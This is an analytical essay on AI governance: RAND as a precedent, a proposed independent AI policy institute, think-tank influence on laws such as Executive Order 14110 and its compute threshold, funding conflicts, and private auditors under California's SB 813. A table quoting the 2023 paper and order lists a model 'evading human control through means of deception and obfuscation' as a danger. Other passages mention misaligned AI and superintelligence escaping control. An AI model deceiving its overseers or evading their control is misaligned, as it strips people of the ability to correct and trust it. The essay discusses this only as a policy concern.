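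RAND's best-known study began in 1951 with a narrower request from the Air Force, which wanted help choosing overseas bases for its bombers. The first jet bombers had a short range, so they had to take off from bases close to the Soviet Union, where Soviet bombers could easily reach them. Air Force planners were not very worried, because they assumed they would have enough warning to strike first. Albert Wohlstetter's team asked what would happen if there was no warning. After visiting bomber bases, the team concluded that the Air Force could not count on getting its bombers into the air after a surprise attack. It recommended moving the bombers farther from the Soviet Union, protecting the bases and relying more on refuelling in flight.

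The idea behind this advice became known as second-strike capability. Suppose each side has 100 bombers, and a surprise attack would destroy 95 of the other side's. In a crisis, each side has a reason to strike first, if only because it expects the other to. If 60 bombers would survive to hit back, striking first gains very little, and both sides can wait. According to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, the study helped shift American strategic thinking towards this kind of deterrence.

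RAND's researchers also formalised the prisoner's dilemma, worked out how a limited war might escalate, and studied how threats and signals influence an opponent. Over about fifteen years, they gave officials much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, and Wallsten thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on it. Some of the ideas began elsewhere. Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946, before he joined RAND, that the chief purpose of the armed forces must now be to avert wars.

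These ideas reached officials through briefings and books. Researchers briefed senior Air Force officers, some of whom disliked what they heard. The Air Force resisted Wohlstetter's recommendations, but in 1960 it accepted the same reasoning for its Atlas missiles, which it moved into protected underground silos. RAND's books reached a wider audience. Robert McNamara read one on the economics of defence shortly before he became defence secretary in 1961, and then hired Charles Hitch, who had co-written it, along with several of Hitch's colleagues. James Digby, who spent forty years at RAND, gives this account in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996).

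Digby was writing for an anniversary volume, and outsiders are less sure how much RAND changed. The historian Bruce Kuklick contends that many brilliant thinkers of the period provided, at best, a rationale for policies that politicians had adopted for their own reasons, according to Barnes & Noble's summary of his book *Blind Oracles*. According to an Independent Institute review of the book, RAND's influence waned between 1946 and 1961, and President Eisenhower had little use for its ideas. Digby and Kuklick could both be largely right. RAND seems to have had limited influence on the White House until a new president and defence secretary wanted the ideas and people it had developed by then.

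### Why AI is a harder subject

Nuclear strategists had two main players to consider, and each could roughly observe the other's weapons. AI involves dozens of governments, thousands of companies and anyone who can download a model. Wallsten, who uses RAND as his precedent, acknowledges that the game theory of the 1950s mostly handled two players, which happened to suit the Cold War. An attack by an AI system can also be hard to trace, and AI has no equivalent of the enrichment level that separates reactor fuel from bomb material.

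He also acknowledges RAND's failures. Its researchers assumed that people behave rationally and predictably, which contributed to terrible mistakes in Vietnam. They also had enormous influence without democratic oversight. Nobody can know whether similar ideas would have emerged without them.

The comparison with RAND has another problem. RAND's customer was rich, owned the weapons, had asked for advice and let the researchers see its plans. An AI institute would mostly study companies that had not asked for its advice and could refuse to show it anything.

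RAND also shows that a government can be patient if it leaves its researchers alone. Wallsten accepts that governments have sustained serious research institutions for decades. He objects that they interfere with new ones and can't easily reform old ones, which is a more convincing argument than the claim that they lack patience.

### Fourteen scholars far from Washington

In March 2026, Wallsten proposed an institute with ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and 20 to 30 visitors a year. It would cost about $12 million a year, slightly more than the US government spends on its testing centre. The scholars would choose their own projects, as they do at the Santa Fe Institute, a small independent research centre in New Mexico. Their work would include publishing a yearly assessment of whether safety frameworks constrain companies, and investigating serious failures.

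Wallsten wants AI companies to pay for much of this without gaining control. They and other donors would put $250 million into an endowment, which would provide about $12.5 million a year at a 5% spending rate. Donors would have no seats on the board, no veto and no way to take the money back. The institute would stay away from capitals such as Washington and Brussels, because Wallsten thinks closeness to politicians erodes independence. He designed these safeguards to avoid the weaknesses of existing bodies.

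| Kind of body | Example | Weakness, in Wallsten's view | His remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | US AI Safety Institute | A new administration can change its purpose | A base outside government |
| University centre | Future of Humanity Institute | The university's priorities can change | Its own board |
| Industry-funded forum | Partnership on AI, founded by technology companies | It produces guidance that its funders can all accept | Money that donors can't withdraw |
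| Company-funded trust | Meta's Oversight Board, with $280 million | It has secure money but reviews only individual content decisions | A mandate based on the unanswered questions |

The Future of Humanity Institute is Wallsten's main evidence against universities. It opened in 2005 within Oxford's philosophy faculty and studied long-term threats to humanity. It had ample funding, including a 2018 grant of up to £13.3 million, but the faculty froze its fundraising in 2020, declined to renew staff contracts in 2023 and closed it in April 2024. Wallsten argues that a well-funded, interdisciplinary centre with a higher profile than its host faculty did not fit the way Oxford runs departments. The institute itself blamed administrative friction, though some accounts also cite controversies over its director, which a separate board would not have resolved. GovAI, where Leung worked when she gave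 her talk, left Oxford to become an independent nonprofit and outlived the institute, its former host. This supports Wallsten's preference for a freestanding institute, but a single case is weak evidence.

An endowment would solve only part of the problem. Wallsten cites research showing that founders have the most influence at the start, when they write an institution's rules and choose its first board. Companies could therefore shape the institute before they lost control of the money. The money may also be hard to raise. The Santa Fe Institute's founders hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but forty years later it still runs recurring deficits. Guaranteed income would also keep an institute going even if its work were useless. Wallsten would revise or abandon his institute if its research had not informed a single decision within five years, and he wants outsiders to judge this because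 any organisation will find reasons to think its work matters.

He spends several pages on reasons he might be wrong. Regulation could entrench the largest companies. Controlling AI might mean controlling computing in general, which could be impossible or politically unacceptable. Governments might do better to adapt the international rules for aviation and shipping than to pay for new theory, and several institutes might do better than one. His most radical doubt is whether AI governance is a definable problem at all. Order on the internet came from technical standards, markets and informal norms, without any strategy devised in advance. He replies that this process also left failures that democracies have spent two decades trying to correct.

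Wallsten finally argues that an unnecessary institute would waste $12 million a year, whereas lacking the right ideas in five or ten years could cost far more. Like the break-even calculation for a $100 million programme, this assumes that the spending would achieve its aim. His proposal is easier to defend on narrower grounds. For example, the yearly assessment of safety frameworks would be useful almost immediately, and others could check its quality.

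### When attention suddenly rises

RAND's breakthrough in 1961 fits a theory that the political scientist John Kingdon published in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). To learn why officials suddenly take up some ideas after ignoring them for years, Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport.

Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a striking new statistic. Specialists develop policies, which they discuss and revise for years whether or not anyone in power is interested. Politics changes with elections, new administrations and shifts in public mood. A major change becomes likely when somebody can join a recognised problem to a workable policy at a favourable political moment, which he called a policy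 window. Windows tend to close quickly, so officials usually choose from policies that specialists have already developed.

One of Kingdon's cases was the health maintenance organisation, which provides medical care for a fixed fee paid in advance. Similar schemes had existed for decades when Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota doctor, proposed the idea in 1970 to the Nixon administration, which wanted a plan to control medical costs. Congress passed a law to promote such organisations in 1973.

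AI safety had a window of this kind in 2026. The White House signed its accord with six companies less than eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. This left little time to write an audit standard, and the accord didn't include one. A think tank that had already written one might have had unusual influence that September.

Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, suggests preparing blueprints for regulation that no government would pass now but that one might want after an AI-related incident or a startling new capability. She was responding to governments’ loss of interest in AI safety, which was obvious by the Paris summit of early 2025, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about the subject.

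Whittlestone has two other suggestions for the meantime. One is to make better arguments to officials and the public. The other is to accept the government's priorities and look for measures that serve them while also reducing the risks from AI. A government interested in growth might fund AI for vaccine development, which would help against engineered diseases, and one worried about national security might prepare for AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. She insists that such measures must genuinely benefit the government's other goals, because a false pretext would damage the integrity of the advice.

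She would ideally like people to do all of this at once, but thinks a single organisation would be unlikely to manage it. Kingdon found that researchers have more influence over which policies officials consider than over which problems get attention, because presidents, legislators and events mostly determine the problems. This suggests that a think tank should start with the blueprints, which look like the best use of its time. Somebody also has to keep them up to date while nobody is interested, which is a good reason for steady funding.

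### Is research what is missing?

Some advocates think AI safety lacks political will more than it lacks research. They complain that governments and companies still haven't adopted measures that experts have recommended for years, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has said that about forty fairly easy steps could deal with much of the danger from misaligned AI, but that companies lack the time or inclination to take them. If he is right, more recommendations will not help much.

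The advocates also think that research and persuasion call for opposite habits, because researchers get credit for saying something new, while officials may need to hear the same thing many times from different people. Industry has an advantage here because it meets officials more often. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outside groups in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one.

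This argument is persuasive for incident reporting and DNA screening, where the next step is fairly clear. It is also a good answer to anyone who expects officials to be persuaded by a disaster, because they may draw a narrow lesson from it. The executive order that followed Mythos, for instance, set up tests for hacking ability but not for loss of control.

But politicians can be ready to act before anyone has worked out a good policy. The FRONTIER Act had an author from each party but still set a weak standard for adequate safeguards. More lobbying for the bill would not have strengthened that standard or helped negotiators work out how to verify an agreement with China. Advocacy is the better investment where experts already agree on a measure, but they don't agree on thresholds or verification.

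Officials may stop trusting an institute's research if it lobbies. Wallsten would employ one person to follow the policy calendar and get papers to the right officials before they decide. He would also spend $800,000 a year on workshops and other meetings, partly to bring officials and company scientists together. That seems a sensible division of labour, provided other organisations do the lobbying.

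### Time and access

On Wallsten's schedule, an institute that opened in 2027 would reach full size around 2030 or 2031. If it followed RAND's model, its fifteen years of work would last until 2042. If dangerous systems arrive in 2029, most of that work will come too late. The first three years would cost only about $20 million, but the institute would employ scarce specialists who could otherwise be writing test standards now.

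A long programme can still produce early results. In 1946, the Air Force gave RAND three weeks to report on whether a satellite was feasible. The report was finished more than a decade before the space race brought it much attention. An AI institute worried about short timelines could also report quickly on the most urgent questions, such as how to verify a pause, and leave a general theory of rivalry between many AI powers for later.

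The objection that researchers without access to frontier models will fall behind is harder to answer. Wallsten says his scholars would not need that access, because "Los Alamos built the bomb and RAND figured out how to live with it." RAND's history suggests otherwise. The Air Force gave RAND's researchers wide access to information about operations, technology, intelligence and plans, and Digby attributes much of their influence to the detailed technical studies behind their advice. Wohlstetter's team could work without uranium, but it had to know how far the bombers could fly and how well the bases could withstand an attack.

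Some research will become outdated faster than other research. The 2025 Brookings verdict on AI research agents, for example, was out of date in little more than a year. The 2013 racing model has remained useful for longer because it depends on incentives rather than what any AI system can do. Research on verification is more vulnerable to technical change. A plan to detect large training runs by their electricity use becomes much less useful if better algorithms make small runs dangerous. The developers' own engineers would probably be the first to notice such a change.

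RAND partly solved this problem by bringing young Air Force officers into its research teams in Santa Monica, where they explained how things worked in practice. Wallsten has budgeted $1.5 million a year for visitors, such as a game theorist, an arms control specialist and an economist. Engineers from METR or Britain's AI Security Institute could take some of those places. They would have to keep developers' secrets, but they could still warn the scholars when an assumption was out of date.

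## Have think tanks set the AI safety agenda, and for whom?

Wallsten would give his institute five years to inform a single decision. It is hard to tell whether existing institutes would pass that test, because officials hear the same idea from many people and seldom say whose paper they read. The best evidence of influence is a draft that officials used, but distinctive wording that appears first in a paper and then in a law is also good evidence. A shared donor, or a former colleague in the relevant office, shows only that an institute had the opportunity to influence a decision.

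### From a paper to a threshold

A regulator has to single out dangerous models before anyone has tested them. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained on "some very large amount of computational resources". On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the first computing threshold of this kind, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government beforehand, describe how it protected the weights and report its red-teaming results (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

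The timing alone proves little, but the wording is harder to explain away. Both texts list abilities that would make a model dangerous.

| Danger | The paper, July 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons, along with radiological and nuclear ones |
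| Hacking | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have come up with the phrase about deception and obfuscation independently. Whoever wrote that part of the order had probably read the paper, unless both groups took the phrase from an earlier text.

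It is less clear who deserves credit for the number. The EU chose 10²⁵, a tenth of the American figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) places the American threshold just above the most capable models of the time and the European one among them, so the two governments shared a method but used it for different purposes. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act kept its figure of 10²⁶. Belfield wrote that the figure had "emerged as a standard", and by then legislators were probably copying one another more than any paper.

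Think tanks share the credit for the 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" with AI companies. Its 24 authors included people from GovAI, Brookings and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but seven listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. The companies' staff contributed useful knowledge of how developers train models, but they were also helping to design rules for their own employers. Anderljung and colleagues warned that their definition of frontier AI was not precise enough for regulation, yet a very similar one appeared in a US presidential order within four months.

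President Trump's June 2026 order uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models it covers (DLA Piper, 2026). That is closer to the paper's main idea of defining frontier models by their dangerous abilities. But officials had just seen from Mythos what a model could do to computer networks, which explains the change well enough without the paper's influence.

### RAND's drafts

RAND's part in Biden's order is better documented. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out the evidence in a hostile letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Days before the signing, Matheny acknowledged that RAND helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz cites a Politico report that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for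 Section 4, which contains the computing threshold.

Cruz adds that the order adopted all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when officials must already have written much of the order, and he may have recommended what he knew they were planning. Matheny's own acknowledgement is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the order would have been different without RAND, since the White House could have got similar text from others.

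The letter is unreliable on some other points. Cruz treats the order as a plan to censor speech. He calls the foundation Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He also describes Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic says Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. However, Matheny belonged to the trust when Biden signed the order, and Cruz was right to ask about that.

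### Failed bills with traceable authors

An institute can write a policy and still fail to get it enacted. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm openly co-sponsored SB 1047 in California, where sponsors usually help draft a bill and find votes for it. Its influence on the text was no secret, but the governor vetoed the bill.

A think tank may also have influenced opponents of regulation. In May 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules. A year later, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into their budget bill, though the Senate removed it. The timing is consistent with Thierer having influenced them. But large technology companies wanted much the same thing and had plenty of lobbyists to ask for it, so the case for his influence is weaker than for RAND's.

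### People in the right offices

An institute can also influence policy through the people it trains. Before he ran RAND, Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's research on AI and computer security. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he did this under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

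Buchanan then helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He clearly influenced the policy, but that doesn't mean CSET or its donors did. The Examiner stresses that Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for nearly all of CSET's work, had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, and that Anthropic later supported the controls. But Anthropic's letter supporting them was sent to the Trump administration in 2025, more than two years after the first major controls, so it doesn't show that the company had asked for them. Buchanan says that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner also points out that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

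The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people in government on a larger scale. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) described it as a pipeline of public servants who understand technology. It pays fellows for one or two years while they work in federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks. An advertisement at Rutgers University gives salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 and lists the White House and the Department of War among past placements. By Horizon's own count, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, it helped more than 150 people into technology policy in three years.

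That number measures opportunities for influence, but critics sometimes treat it as proof of influence. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, gives an example in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. AlgorithmWatch says this demonstrates a direct channel of influence. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he was interested in AI before Katz arrived. In their May 2024 roadmap, the four senators asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and included no binding safety rules, which is unlikely to be what a donor worried about catastrophe would have wanted.

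To show that a fellow made a difference, researchers would have to compare offices that got one with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Horizon could help by keeping records of both groups.

Donors on the industry side use the same methods. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of a senior official in the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies at the time. According to the Daily Herald, a Washington network that received money from Peter Thiel's venture capital firm helped draft the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. Helping to draft a law is strong evidence of influence by the standard applied to RAND.

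Some interests can influence policy without a think tank because they have seats on the president's council of science advisers (PCAST), which is assessing AI risks for the White House task force. Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) counts one scientist among the council's first appointees and criticises the number of billionaires and technology executives. The group campaigns against corporate influence, but anyone can check its count against the list of members.

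### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest donor to AI safety work. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025 to all its causes, including malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The next-largest donors give much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million in 2025.

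Open Philanthropy has been candid about wanting influence. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, it set out to support both research and "practice and influence", by which it meant getting good ideas adopted. Its grants to policy institutes include $11.5 million over two years to a think tank that works on AI standards and international agreements, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* compiles grants to Horizon from tax filings, and the table lists money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

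| Recipient | Amount | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $97 million | 2019–2021 | Washington Examiner |
| RAND, two gifts | $16 million | 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND, two gifts | $7.5 million | 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $6 million | After July 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 | Grantable |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million | Two years from 2025 | Longterm Wiki |

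CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND does. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government agencies, and would survive without Open Philanthropy, though its AI work might be different. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the gifts, and said it made the first one partly because it admired his earlier work. That gives the donor little control over individual reports, but it didn't need much if Matheny already shared its priorities.

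The filings don't show who originally gave some of Horizon's money. About $14 million of the $30.1 million in recorded grants from 2022 to 2024 came through National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage accounts for donors whom the filings don't have to name.

Technology companies' gifts to think tanks are much harder to add up. US law requires private foundations to list their grants, but most nonprofits don't have to name their donors publicly, and companies don't have to publish every gift. Safety donors may therefore look more dominant than they are, because more of their giving is on record. When an institute publishes a paper opposing state AI laws, readers usually can't tell how much of the paper's funding came from companies subject to those laws unless the institute discloses it.

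The best-known dispute over company money involves New America, a Washington think tank. In 2017 it dismissed Barry Lynn, who ran its research on monopolies, two months after he praised a large European fine against Google. The New York Times reported that Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. New America's president denied that Google had any say in the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues. Outsiders can't tell whether Google influenced the dismissal, but other researchers who depend on its money would have noticed it.

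### AlgorithmWatch's objections

Loi and his co-authors accept that AI poses long-term risks, but object to how effective altruism and longtermism have made those risks the priority. Effective altruism tries to do the most good by carefully comparing options, often with numbers. Longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the far future should usually outweigh their effects now. Many of the donors and researchers who built the AI safety field came from these movements.

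AlgorithmWatch first criticizes what it calls technological determinism, arguing that people who assume superintelligence is coming ask how to make it safe and stop asking whether anyone should build it. This is a good criticism of developers who describe general intelligence as an engineering problem they have already solved. It is less fair to safety advocates as a group, because some of them want governments to stop the technology. A bill to ban superintelligence, like the one Sanders and Casar introduced, only makes sense if its supporters think superintelligence is avoidable.

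The next objection is false precision. An analyst who multiplies a 1% chance of extinction by trillions of future lives gets a number so large that it outweighs any present injustice, yet the 1% usually comes from expert opinion. Such methods may also favour dangers that are easy to model, though Loi and colleagues admit that this claim needs more research. They sketch a slower route to disaster in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries lose the ability to cooperate, and nobody can then deal with a real threat to humanity.

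They are right about the arithmetic, and the break-even calculation for a $100 million programme has the same weakness even though it leaves out future generations. But the laws that came out of the safety debate don't depend on such numbers. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the deaths, injuries or damage that one incident could cause, and a legislator can support that without taking a view on the distant future.

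AlgorithmWatch also thinks the focus on extinction only looks neutral. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so advocates can present their work as above politics, while questions about dignity and justice are left out because they are hard to put in a formula. This seems correct, and is a good reason to keep philosophers' calculations out of final decisions. Any ranking of priorities leaves something out, though, and AlgorithmWatch is more open about this than most, since it calls its own approach "rights-first".

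Its last objection is that a focus on distant risks suits the companies. Either superintelligence stays under control and the profits continue, or it escapes and profits no longer matter. In both cases, a company can look responsible without changing what it sells today. A commentary in Undark similarly argues that it is much easier for developers to warn of a hypothetical threat than to fix the harm their products already do.

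That suspicion was reasonable before legislators acted on the warnings, but it fits less well with what has happened since. Companies may like talk about catastrophic risk, but many have fought binding rules on it. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, and Leading the Future campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor.

### Do warnings about catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether catastrophic risks draw the public's attention from present ones. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others headlines about present problems such as discrimination or about the benefits of AI. They then asked how worried people were about different risks.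 Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did in any case. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate should not be "either-or".

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim. But the participants read only a few headlines, which is very different from following years of news coverage, and they did not have to divide a budget. It is also easier for a person to worry about two things at once than for a parliamentary committee to write two laws.

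Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that it still faces some zero-sum decisions between its funds. The alternatives are mostly causes such as malaria, housing and farm animals, so if it had never funded AI safety, it would probably have spent the money on those and not on work on biased hiring software. AlgorithmWatch's complaint about unequal resources still stands even if AI safety diverted no money from such work, because an institute with $11.5 million can hire more people to meet officials than a small rights group can.

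Concern about catastrophic risk most plausibly crowds out other AI issues by taking up legislative time. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but not its duties for frontier models, which a critic could cite as evidence, though late standards and unprepared firms can also explain the delay. A careful study would compare what legislative committees worked on before and after catastrophic risk became prominent.

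Some work serves both concerns. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, and that researchers can reduce whatever risk there is by solving tangible problems first. Loi and colleagues agree that the two kinds of research could inform each other, but not while one side's method gives extinction overwhelming weight. That may be true of committed longtermists, but a government can fund both kinds of research without adopting their method.

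### Who gains if the advice becomes law?

Asking the same two questions about every institute is fairer than what people often do, which is to use funding to dismiss institutes they already disagree with. Would the donor make money if governments followed the institute's advice, and would the institute lose money if it reached the opposite conclusion?

Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety institutes, has had a mixed financial interest in their work. He owned part of Anthropic, and strict rules would cost Anthropic money, though they might cost its rivals more. In 2025 he moved the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He no longer profits personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. The institutes' own incentives are a greater concern, because an institute whose grant is for "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" would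 hurt its chances of renewal by finding that those risks are small.

Industry-funded institutes have the more obvious conflict of interest, because the rules they study would directly raise or lower their donors' costs. Their arguments can still be sound, as is R Street's warning that large companies may welcome rules their small rivals can't afford.

Most donors to rights groups don't sell AI, so they do well on the first question. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* counts 17 funding partners supporting 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries. But these organisations have an interest in present harms remaining the top priority, just as safety institutes have an interest in prioritising catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch's argument about false precision is right, but its complaint about safety institutes' resources isn't disinterested, because it competes with them for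 donors and for officials' time.

Readers can use these answers to decide what to check. They should look hardest at a safety institute's estimate of how likely a disaster is, and at an industry-funded institute's estimate of what the rules would cost. They might also ask whether a rights group has considered dangers that have not yet harmed anyone.

### Safeguards

Disclosing donors is the easiest safeguard against their influence on a think tank. The Niskanen Center (2026), a Washington think tank, publishes a monthly list of everyone with an active contribution of $10,000 or more. The July 2026 list gives the amount, the dates and the department that gets the money. Readers can see, for example, that Quadrivium Foundation is paying $1 million towards the centre's work on abundance, climate and governance until March 2028. Donors can still ask to stay anonymous, provided the centre knows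 who they are. An institute that works on AI should refuse that request from anyone with a large stake in an AI developer, because readers most need to know about those donors.

Personal ties matter too. Coefficient Giving's chief executive discloses in a footnote to his letter that his wife works for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient funds. He could easily have left this out. A rule requiring such disclosures would place almost no burden on institutes.

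Mixed funding protects an institute only if its donors hold different views of AI. CSET would have been in serious trouble if Open Philanthropy had lost interest in 2021, and its researchers must have known that. But an institute whose eleven donors all share one view of AI is hardly more independent than an institute with one donor. A few donors who expect to dislike some of the results would help, as would a public grant that no single donor can outbid.

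Published dissent is rarer. The authorship disclaimer in *Frontier AI Regulation* is honest but not very useful, because a reader can't tell whether the doubts about licensing came from OpenAI's staff or from the think tanks. Judges who disagree with a ruling sign a separate opinion giving their reasons, and a paper with 24 authors could include something similar in a page or two.

Governments could do the most, because they know whose drafts they used. After the president signs an executive order, the White House could publish the text it received from outsiders, with the names of the people who sent it. It could also list every official on loan from a university or think tank, name the main donors to that person's employer, and keep the official out of decisions about the employer's proposals. The same rule should apply to drafts from companies and their trade associations. With this record,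 Cruz would not have needed to write to RAND to find out what it had done.

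## Can private auditors and insurers work under a government floor?

In September 2026, California enacted SB 813, which lets the state designate private organisations as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, as the source of the bill. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it together with AB 1405, a companion bill on AI auditors.

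Both laws are based on the assumption that there is a middle option between a government inspecting developers itself and trusting them to inspect themselves. The government can set a legal minimum and leave much of the daily checking to private bodies, which can pay engineers more than a public agency can. But somebody then has to oversee those private bodies.

### Persuasion first, penalties later

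Much of the theory behind such arrangements comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They thought a regulator should match its response to each firm's behaviour instead of being always strict or always lenient. Even well-meaning firms start to hide their mistakes if inspectors punish every breach, but cheats ignore inspectors who only give advice.

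A responsive regulator therefore begins with persuasion. If the firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom, provided that firms believe the regulator will escalate if necessary. When a firm starts to comply, the regulator returns to milder measures. The same strategy of cooperating first, retaliating against cheating, and forgiving once it stops often works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

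Regulators struggle to enforce rules when they lack penalties between persuasion and shutdown. In 2026 the US government could ask developers to cooperate, or it could shut their models down, as it did to Anthropic for nineteen days, but it had few options in between. Nobody would believe a threat to close a company over a late incident report. California can impose fines, but they are too small to worry a firm competing closely with rivals.

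Responsive regulation also assumes that the firm and the regulator will get another chance after a breach. They will after a late report or sloppy paperwork, but they may not if the breach involves a model that could help someone start a pandemic. In such a case, the regulator should start with measures that are among its toughest.

Ayres and Braithwaite also describe "enforced self-regulation", in which a firm writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and the law punishes the firm for breaking them. California's SB 53 comes close to this but does not require the regulator's approval. To guard against regulatory capture, they would let public-interest groups see what the regulator sees, join its negotiations with firms, and sue when it fails to act. A think tank with those rights could check compliance much better than one that reads only what companies publish.

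### A market for regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a five-step scheme in which private organisations do most of the regulating.

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
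4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors its clients and penalises those that break them.
5. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any private regulator that falls short.

In the power-network example, the government would require that no released model give attackers serious help. One private regulator might test models against practice networks before release, while another relied more on monitoring how customers used them afterwards. Developers would compare the two on cost and delay. If models under the second regulator were repeatedly used in real attacks, the government would withdraw its licence, and its clients would have to move to another regulator.

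The scheme addresses two weaknesses of public regulation, because private regulators can pay market salaries and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. The government has to judge only a handful of regulators instead of every model. Clark's company would be among those regulated, but the scheme would be stricter on developers than most current laws.

Its weak point is the fifth step. A government can count car crashes, but a bad regulator of rare catastrophes may look good for years. Suppose a private regulator approves three models a year, and each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Its chance of going five years without one is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. A much better regulator, whose models each carry a 0.5% risk, would have a 93% chance, so five years of results would hardly distinguish the two.

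The government would therefore have to test the private regulators' work directly. It could give each regulator a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether the regulator finds it, or repeat a sample of the regulator's tests. This requires government experts, though fewer than the government would need to examine every model itself.

### What California enacted

SB 813 began much closer to a regulatory market than it ended. Under the 2025 drafts, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers some legal protection. In one draft, it was a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage. By May 2025, it instead created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim would have had to rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations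 Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

Legislators then removed the presumption. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

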